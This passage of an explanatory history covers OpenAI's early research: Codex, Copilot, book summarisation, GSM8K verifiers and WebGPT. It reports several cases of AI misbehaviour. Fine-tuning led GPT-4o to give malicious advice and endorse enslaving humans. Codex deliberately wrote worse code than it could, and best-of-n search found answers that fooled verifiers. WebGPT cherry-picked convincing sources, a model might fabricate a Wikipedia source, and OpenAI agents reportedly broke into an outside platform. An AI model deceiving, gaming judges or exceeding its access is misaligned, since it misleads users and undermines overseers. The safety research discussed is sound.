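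OpenAI has since written much more detailed rules for how its own models should behave. It published the first version of these rules, called the Model Spec, in May 2024 and revised it repeatedly in 2025. OpenAI's rules take priority over developers' instructions, which take priority over users'. Customers can therefore still adjust a model, as PALMS proposed, but only within OpenAI's limits. In August 2025 OpenAI reported asking more than 1,000 people around the world to judge model answers on contested subjects. It changed parts of the Model Spec in response, but it did not adopt everything they favoured and kept the final decision for itself.

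Solaiman and Dennison thought that PALMS could in theory make a model support nearly any position. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues showed, in *Emergent Misalignment*, that fine-tuning could spread bad behaviour far beyond the subject of the examples. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of code that contained security holes, without any warning to the user. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were like this. When the researchers changed the training requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a class, the effect disappeared, which suggests that the intention behind the examples mattered as well as the code itself. Later that year, OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred good examples could largely undo the damage. A small dataset can therefore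 improve or damage a model's behaviour, and a company that lets customers fine-tune its models needs to check more than the behaviour the customer meant to change.

### Codex and the pass@k score

The GPT-3 models behind Codex learned to program from GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where programmers store and share code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how the researchers collected Python files from 54 million public projects, filtered them down to 159 gigabytes and fine-tuned models of up to 12 billion parameters on them. Starting from GPT-3 made training faster but, to the researchers' surprise, gave no better final result than starting from scratch, perhaps because there was so much code.

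Chen and colleagues graded generated programs by running them. Researchers had often graded a program by its similarity to a reference answer, which is a poor test because programs that look very different can do the same thing, and changing one character can change what a program does. The team's benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 problems, with an average of 7.7 automatic tests per problem. Each problem gives the opening line of a function and a description of what the function should do. The team wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to most published exercises.

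The score, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. To estimate it, the researchers generated n programs for each problem, counted the c correct ones and averaged this quantity over the problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose that a model writes five programs for a problem and two are correct. There are ten ways to choose two of the five, and three of those pairs contain only wrong programs. So pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, with p set to the observed 40%, gives 64%. It is too low because it allows the same program to be picked twice. Chen and colleagues used 200 programs per problem.

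| Model | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 12 billion parameters | 0% | near 0% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion (an open model trained partly on code) | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex, 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |
| Codex-S, 12 billion | 37.7% | 77.5% |

According to the paper's abstract, Codex solved 70.2% of the test problems when given 100 attempts at each. Codex-S is a version of Codex fine-tuned further on correct, self-contained functions, which resemble the test problems more than ordinary code files do.

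HumanEval's tests can be used to find a correct program among the 100 attempts, but a programmer who wants a suggestion usually has no tests ready. When the researchers instead chose the program to which Codex-S gave the highest average probability per token, it passed 44.5% of the time. That was better than a single attempt but far below the 77.5% reached with tests. That October, OpenAI trained a separate model, called a verifier, to choose among attempted solutions to mathematics problems.

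Codex was bad at long instructions. Chen and colleagues chained together simple operations on a piece of text, such as converting it to lower case and then removing every third character. Each added step cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. Codex also mixed up which operation belonged to which variable, as DALL·E mixed up which colour belonged to which piece of clothing. The researchers expected a strong student who had taken one introductory course to solve more of HumanEval than Codex.

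*A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) reports that a later Codex model, code-davinci-002, solved 47.0% of HumanEval problems with one attempt. By 2024 the best general-purpose models were solving about 90%, and HumanEval was no longer useful for comparing them.

### Copying the user's mistakes

The paper's most important safety finding was that Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of when the prompt contained subtle bugs. Telling it to write correct code did not close the gap, which was wider in larger models.

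This happens because Codex was trained to continue a file in the most likely way, and in real projects careless code tends to follow careless code. A larger model is better at detecting what sort of file it is continuing, so it imitates a bad programmer more accurately. Chen and colleagues called this misalignment, because the model was able to do what the user wanted but didn't. They expected the problem to get worse with scale and warned that a much more capable model, trained to win users' approval, might write harmful code that looked right even on careful inspection.

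OpenAI released an improved Codex through the API on 10 August as a free private beta. The model worked in more than a dozen programming languages and could take in 14 kilobytes of Python code at once, compared with 4 for GPT-3. OpenAI (2021) noted that GPT-3 could affect the world only through its readers, while Codex could operate other software. The company again promised to review applications and expand access gradually. OpenAI (2022) reported that 70 applications were using Codex within nine months.

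### How secure was Copilot's code?

The best known of these applications was GitHub Copilot, which had launched as a preview in June 2021. Copilot reads the code around a programmer's cursor, sends some of it to a server and suggests how to continue. By May 2022, it was supplying about 35% of its users' code in some languages.

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (August 2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues tested whether Copilot's suggestions were secure. They wrote 89 unfinished programs in which an obvious way to continue would create a known security weakness, and asked Copilot for up to 25 suggestions for each. This produced 1,689 usable programs, about 40% of which were vulnerable. They checked most with CodeQL, a scanner that also belongs to GitHub, and the rest by hand.

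The main part of the study covered 18 of the 25 weaknesses that the security organisation MITRE considered most dangerous. Of the 1,084 programs, 477 (44%) were vulnerable. The rate was 50% in C, where programmers manage memory themselves, and 38% in Python. In one C example, Copilot's code set aside 32 characters for a number that could need more than 40, so the program might write over neighbouring memory. Copilot's first suggestion was vulnerable in 24 of the 54 scenarios.

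The researchers chose situations in which mistakes were likely, so the 40% figure does not measure how much of all Copilot code is insecure. They also did not give the same tasks to human programmers. On the other hand, they checked each program only for the one weakness its task was designed to test and gave incomplete code the benefit of the doubt. A study by Fu and colleagues of Copilot code in real GitHub projects is a better guide to ordinary use. About a quarter of its JavaScript snippets had security problems, according to the review *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025). The review also found that newer versions of Copilot still produced insecure code.

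Pearce's team thought that Copilot had learned insecure practices from code on GitHub. They also found a hint of the effect that Chen and colleagues had described. When the prompt loaded its database password in the recommended way, one of 22 programs had a password written into the code, compared with 11 of 22 when it didn't.

### Whose code was it?

Much of the code on GitHub carries an open-source licence, which lets others reuse it under certain conditions. They usually have to include the author's name and the licence, but Copilot's suggestions included neither.

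The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for software that users can study and change, called Copilot "unacceptable and unjust" in July 2021. Its first complaint was that Copilot ran on GitHub's servers and required software that was not fully free. It considered the copyright questions open, including whether training on licensed code was fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. It offered $500 each for papers on these questions.

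Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, said that such training was fair use and that the output belonged to the person using the tool. GitHub's own study found that about 0.1% of suggestions contained code copied word for word from the training data. AI Business' *OpenAI upgrades Codex machine learning assistant* reported that GitHub was working on tools to reduce copying and give developers credit. GitHub later added an optional filter that blocks suggestions matching public code. OpenAI had told the US patent office in 2019 that well-constructed systems generally did not reproduce substantial parts of any particular work. Copying at a rate of 0.1% is rare for any one user, but it still produces many copies across a service with tens of thousands of users.

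In November 2022 a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub* records that a judge dismissed most of the original claims in May 2023. The main surviving dispute concerned a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 that forbids removing copyright information, such as an author's name, from a work. The programmers cited cases where Copilot had reproduced their code almost exactly, without attribution.

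The programmers lost this part on 16 September 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Circuit Judge Miller (2026) accepted that they faced a real enough risk of harm to sue. But in the court's view, Copilot creates a new work that never contained the copyright information, so there is nothing for it to remove. The programmers also argued that the companies had broken the law at the input stage, but the court refused to consider this argument because it came too late.

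The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, called it a win for programmers, though the plaintiffs were also programmers. The narrow ruling doesn't decide whether training on licensed code infringes copyright, and two claims for breach of contract remain. Those claims may matter more than the one they lost to plaintiffs whose main condition was attribution.

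### One name, two products

OpenAI withdrew the Codex models from the API in March 2023. In *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, Willison criticised the company for giving only three days' notice, which he thought would make developers doubt they could rely on OpenAI. Codex had been free throughout its beta, and newer general-purpose models could also write code. Academics had used Codex in many experiments that others could not repeat without it, and after they complained, OpenAI let researchers keep access.

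OpenAI reused the name Codex in 2025 for a different kind of product. In April it launched Codex CLI, an open-source program that works on code on the user's own computer, and in May it launched a Codex agent that runs on OpenAI's servers and can handle many tasks at once. The 2021 model continued text, and the programmer had to test the result, whereas the agent can read a whole project, edit its files, run the tests and try again when they fail. Codex is still OpenAI's coding agent in late 2026, and the name's newer meaning has largely replaced the old one. Even in the Copilot case, which began more than two years before the agent existed, Miller described Codex as a tool that "works autonomously".

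## Book summaries, mathematics problems and WebGPT: training models to judge or be judged

Learning from human feedback only works if people can tell which of two outputs is better. This is easy with a summary of a short article, but much harder with a summary of a novel the judge hasn't read, a page of arithmetic with one wrong step, or a confidently written paragraph on an unfamiliar subject. Between 23 September and 16 December 2021, OpenAI published a post on each of these three harder cases, and none of the systems described was for sale.

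### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) found that the people they hired took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour to summarise it. Collecting thousands of judgements of whole books would have been far too slow, so the researchers used recursive task decomposition. A program cuts the book into sections, and a fine-tuned GPT-3 summarises each one. The program then joins neighbouring summaries and gives them back to the same model to summarise, repeating this until one summary is left.

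*Romeo and Juliet* has 25,433 words, according to Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*. The model condensed the play into 72 section summaries totaling 5,809 words, then condensed those into seven summaries totaling 692 words, and those into one of 116 words. Because a late scene makes little sense by itself, the model also received as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit in its input.

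Training began with imitation learning on summaries that people had written. People then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the researchers used those choices to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. Judges saw only the text given to the model, either a short passage of the book or a set of lower-level summaries. One of these tasks took less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarise a whole book. Comparing summaries was about three times as fast as writing them, and after the first 10,000 to 20,000 written examples, comparisons improved the model more than further written examples did.

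For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books from 2020, which were too new to be in GPT-3's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the others. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) reports that 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, about the average for human-written ones, and 15% scored 5. Roughly four in five scored lower. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events.

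OpenAI had to correct another result. The researchers had given the summaries to a question-answering model and tested it on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts. After learning of earlier work with better results, OpenAI changed the post to call its own results "competitive". That is generous on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the reference answers, where the best version scored 21.6 and the earlier system 32.0. The scores were much closer on METEOR, another such measure, at 10.6 and 11.1.

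Judges who see only lower-level summaries can check a new summary against them, but can't tell whether those lower-level summaries match the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance. The model, which saw only that passage, reported a proposal of marriage. A judge at the next level would find the proposal in the lower-level summary and might penalise a new summary that left it out.

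Judges also can't notice details that earlier summaries left out. In a detective story, a detail may seem trivial until the last chapter. Resentment between two characters may build through moments too small for a chapter summary. Wu and colleagues found that summaries of whole books got lower ratings than the summaries at any single stage, because errors accumulated. Judges agreed less with each other when the summaries they were given were incoherent, which made their feedback less useful for training. The last large model trained on all levels was worse than the one before it, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They thought letting judges consult the original text might have helped, but the models of the time couldn't take in enough text to do the same.

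Leading models can now process a whole novel at once, but people still can't check the summary without reading the book. In 2024 Yekyung Kim and colleagues therefore hired people who had already read the 26 recent books in their study. About 90% of the claims in the best model's summaries were faithful to the books, but language models used as judges could not reliably find the unfaithful ones.

### A second model to mark the answers

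OpenAI trained a model to judge solutions to mathematics problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school problems written by hired workers, each taking two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. One problem is to find how much food a kennel needs for a week if its three German shepherds each eat 5 kilograms a day and its two bulldogs each eat 3. The answer is (3 × 5 + 2 × 3) × 7 = 147 kilograms. A fine-tuned GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters counted only one shepherd, got the bulldogs' ration wrong and answered 49. Language models at the time could not go back and correct a mistake.

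The researchers fine-tuned one model, the generator, on about 7,500 of the problems and had it write 100 solutions to each. They marked a solution correct if its final answer was right, which gave them about 750,000 marked solutions without further human work. They then trained a copy of the generator, called the verifier, to predict the mark. For each new problem, they generated 100 solutions and chose the one the verifier scored highest (best-of-n selection).

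The researchers stopped training the generator after two passes through the problems, because with more training its solutions became too similar to choose between. They also had the verifier score each solution after every token. This eventually worked better than a single score at the end, probably because it pushed the verifier to assess the reasoning and not just memorise answers. However, the marking was flawed because it counted a solution as correct even if it reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

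OpenAI reported that its system solved 55% of the problems on a test where a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. The children were volunteers, so their score is only a rough guide to what children of that age can do.

The 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one. OpenAI compared the verifier's effect to making the model 30 times larger. The smaller models take less computation to train and less space to store, but more computation to produce an answer. If computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, writing and scoring 100 solutions with two 6-billion-parameter models takes about seven times as much as writing one solution with the 175-billion-parameter model.

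Cobbe and colleagues found that the smaller model's accuracy rose as the number of candidate solutions increased to about 400, then fell. They suggested that a longer search eventually finds wrong solutions that fool the verifier, which is a form of over-optimisation against a learned judge. If one candidate in 1,000 is wrong but scores higher than any correct solution, the chance of having at least one such candidate is about 10% among 100 candidates, 33% among 400 and 96% among 3,200. Meanwhile, the benefit of extra candidates shrinks, because most problems that the generator can solve already have a correct solution among the candidates. Choosing the final answer by a vote among the highest-scoring solutions helped, presumably because wrong solutions often give different answers.

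### What happened to GSM8K

Cobbe and colleagues extended the trend from fine-tuning alone and estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, more than 50,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of GSM8K. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 92% in March 2023. The estimate was so far off partly because later models benefited much more from writing out their working. The 2021 paper had already shown some benefit, as the 6-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when the researchers trained it to give only the final answer.

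By 2024 the best models scored about 95% on GSM8K, and the test could no longer separate them. Some of the remaining errors were due to faults in the test itself. In 2021 the hired workers still disagreed on the answers to 1.7% of a sample of problems after corrections, and Cobbe and colleagues warned that there might be more subtle errors. In 2025 researchers at MIT re-examined the 1,319 test problems, removed 110 as ambiguous or faulty and corrected the answers to ten others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B had each made 45 errors on the old test. On the cleaned version, Claude made 2 and Llama 17, so the faulty problems had hidden a real difference between the models.

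Models may also have seen the problems, or close copies of them, during training. To check, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems in the same style in 2024. Some families of models did up to 8% worse on these, which suggests contamination, but the leading models did about as well as on the originals. Their high scores therefore reflected a real ability to solve such problems.

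The 2021 verifier chose among finished solutions and did not change the model that wrote them. Since 2025, developers have routinely used similar checks to train reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer. In training, DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, attempted problems with known answers. A simple program checked its answers, and reinforcement learning made successful reasoning more likely. DeepSeek did not use a learned judge for these problems, partly because the model might learn to exploit it.

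However, a program that checks final answers can't grade a proof. For DeepSeekMath-V2 (November 2025), DeepSeek trained a verifier to grade whole proofs and used the grades as rewards for the model that wrote the proofs. This made OpenAI's idea of a learned verifier part of training, so any weakness in the verifier matters more.

### How WebGPT searched and learned

WebGPT answered questions with the help of a text-only web browser. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, in *WebGPT*, gave GPT-3 a short description of its situation, including the question, part of the current page, its past actions and the number of actions left. The model replied with a command:

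| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Microsoft's Bing |
| Click | Follows a numbered link |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next place where some text appears |
| Scroll, Top, Back | Moves around a page or returns to the previous one |
| Quote | Saves a passage as a reference |
| End | Stops browsing and starts the answer, or skips the question |

For a question about how to train crows to bring gifts, the model might run a search, open a page on gifts from crows, save a sentence and return to the results. Its only memory between commands was the description. After at most 100 actions, it wrote an answer from the saved passages.

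GPT-3 couldn't use these commands without further training, so people recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of how to answer questions with the browser, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. People then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and the researchers used around 16,000 of these comparisons to train a reward model to score answers. If one answer scored a point higher than another, people were expected to prefer it about 73% of the time.

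The best system had 175 billion parameters and used best-of-n selection, browsing separately for each of 64 answers and then picking one. People preferred the selected answer to a human demonstrator's 56% of the time, with ties counted as half. Imitation alone would not normally get above 50%, so the comparisons probably helped. But the system chose from 64 attempts, while the human wrote only one. People also preferred its answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues gave this result less weight because the Reddit answers had a different purpose and style, which made it easier to guess which answer came from the model.

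The same reward model gave different results depending on how the researchers used it. Judges preferred best-of-64 selection to plain imitation 68% of the time, but reinforcement learning only 58% of the time. Using both was little better than selection alone. Selection may have done better because it lets the system visit many more websites before choosing, or because reinforcement learning more easily over-optimises against the reward model.

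In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, the last two of whom had jointly led WebGPT with Reiichiro Nakano and Suchir Balaji, measured over-optimisation directly. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimised harder against a small model, its score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, the large model's score followed

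R = d(α − βd), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

Here d measures how far selection moves the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the small reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/2β. Going from 64 candidates to 400 raises d only from about 1.8 to 2.2, so selection needs a very large number of candidates to push the true score far below its peak. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further without extra computation per answer.

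### True answers and convincing sources

One question in TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods, is what happens if you smash a mirror. With one prompt, GPT-3's answer was that you would have seven years of bad luck. WebGPT's answer was that you might cut yourself and annoy people.

On TruthfulQA, WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. Informativeness matters because a model can get a perfect score for truth by always saying "I have no comment", as GPT-3 did for 49% of the questions when given another prompt. WebGPT beat GPT-3 on both measures but fell well short of people, whose answers were true 94% of the time in the original TruthfulQA study. It sometimes relied on bad websites, and once said that the power of thought could make a wish come true. In 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja exposed a weakness in TruthfulQA's multiple-choice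 version by showing that simple rules could get 79.6% without seeing the questions. WebGPT's scores came from the version with written answers.

OpenAI made WebGPT cite its sources mainly to help the people judging it. Someone who doesn't know a subject can still check whether a quoted passage supports a claim about it. Different judges are also more likely to agree on that than on whether the claim is true, which gives the reward model more consistent data. But the judge then depends on the model to choose the evidence. OpenAI warned that a capable enough model would "cherry-pick sources it expects humans to find convincing", even if they misrepresented the evidence overall. It already saw signs of this in WebGPT, which tended to accept a question's assumptions and find support for them. OpenAI hoped that debate, in which models look for evidence on both sides, would help.

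AI search products later made cited answers common, but many citations are still poor. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, in 31% of the answers. These failures were more basic than the cherry-picking OpenAI had worried about, though the study covered only news and the assistants available in mid-2025.

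### The argument over web access

WebGPT used the live web during training as well as afterwards. OpenAI acknowledged that this created a new kind of risk, since even searching and following links can have side effects. OpenAI judged the model far too weak to exploit them dangerously, and said it was working on safeguards for more capable ones. WebGPT couldn't submit forms, but Nakano and colleagues noted that a model with that ability might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer, and that reinforcement learning would probably reward it for doing so. They thought developers should have to provide stronger evidence of safety as models improved, even for web access during training.

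On the forums where AI safety researchers debate, one critic described WebGPT as roughly reinforcement learning on the internet and called this one of the worst directions AI could take. The critic didn't think GPT-3 itself was dangerous, but objected that such training rewards a model for acting independently where its actions can have permanent effects, and that OpenAI's example would encourage others. The description doesn't quite fit the best version of WebGPT, which used imitation and selection, but OpenAI had trained other versions with reinforcement learning. Another user pointed out that following a link shouldn't change anything on a website, but on badly designed sites it can log people out or delete files.

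Hilton had already addressed the general worry in an essay on truthful language models. He took it seriously but thought the case for it was weak. He argued that the more capable a model is, the less access it needs to cause harm, so only very heavy restrictions would make much difference, and these would make research much more expensive. He preferred to find problems while the stakes were low. But he saw training models on tasks that require real effects on the world as a clear line, and thought researchers should consider carefully before crossing it. The critic replied that the first argument showed only that restrictions were costly, not that they were unnecessary, and that even limited ones could make it harder for a model to learn to manipulate people.

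Paul Christiano, who had suggested the project with Beth Barnes, defended it more strongly. He thought the main danger came from making models more intelligent, and he preferred a less intelligent model with web access to a more intelligent one without it. He argued that if a model is safe only because it has no web access, a single leak could be catastrophic, and that researchers would learn something useful if a successor to WebGPT cheated in a visible but harmless way. He had told the team early on that the case for serious risk was very weak. He doubted that WebGPT accounted for even 0.1% of the risk from OpenAI's work, while the critic thought 1% was more reasonable.

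Christiano's best argument was that WebGPT itself could do very little, while the critic's was about what would come next. Christiano granted that publishing WebGPT might have done more harm than good by drawing interest to the area, though he didn't think so. WebGPT's influence is hard to judge. Facebook researchers had connected a language model to a search engine about six months earlier, although theirs could not choose links to follow. OpenAI's first browsing tool for ChatGPT, in March 2023, still couldn't submit forms, but its Operator agent, released in January 2025, could fill them in and place orders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into an outside platform during an evaluation, the independent evaluator METR reported the following month.
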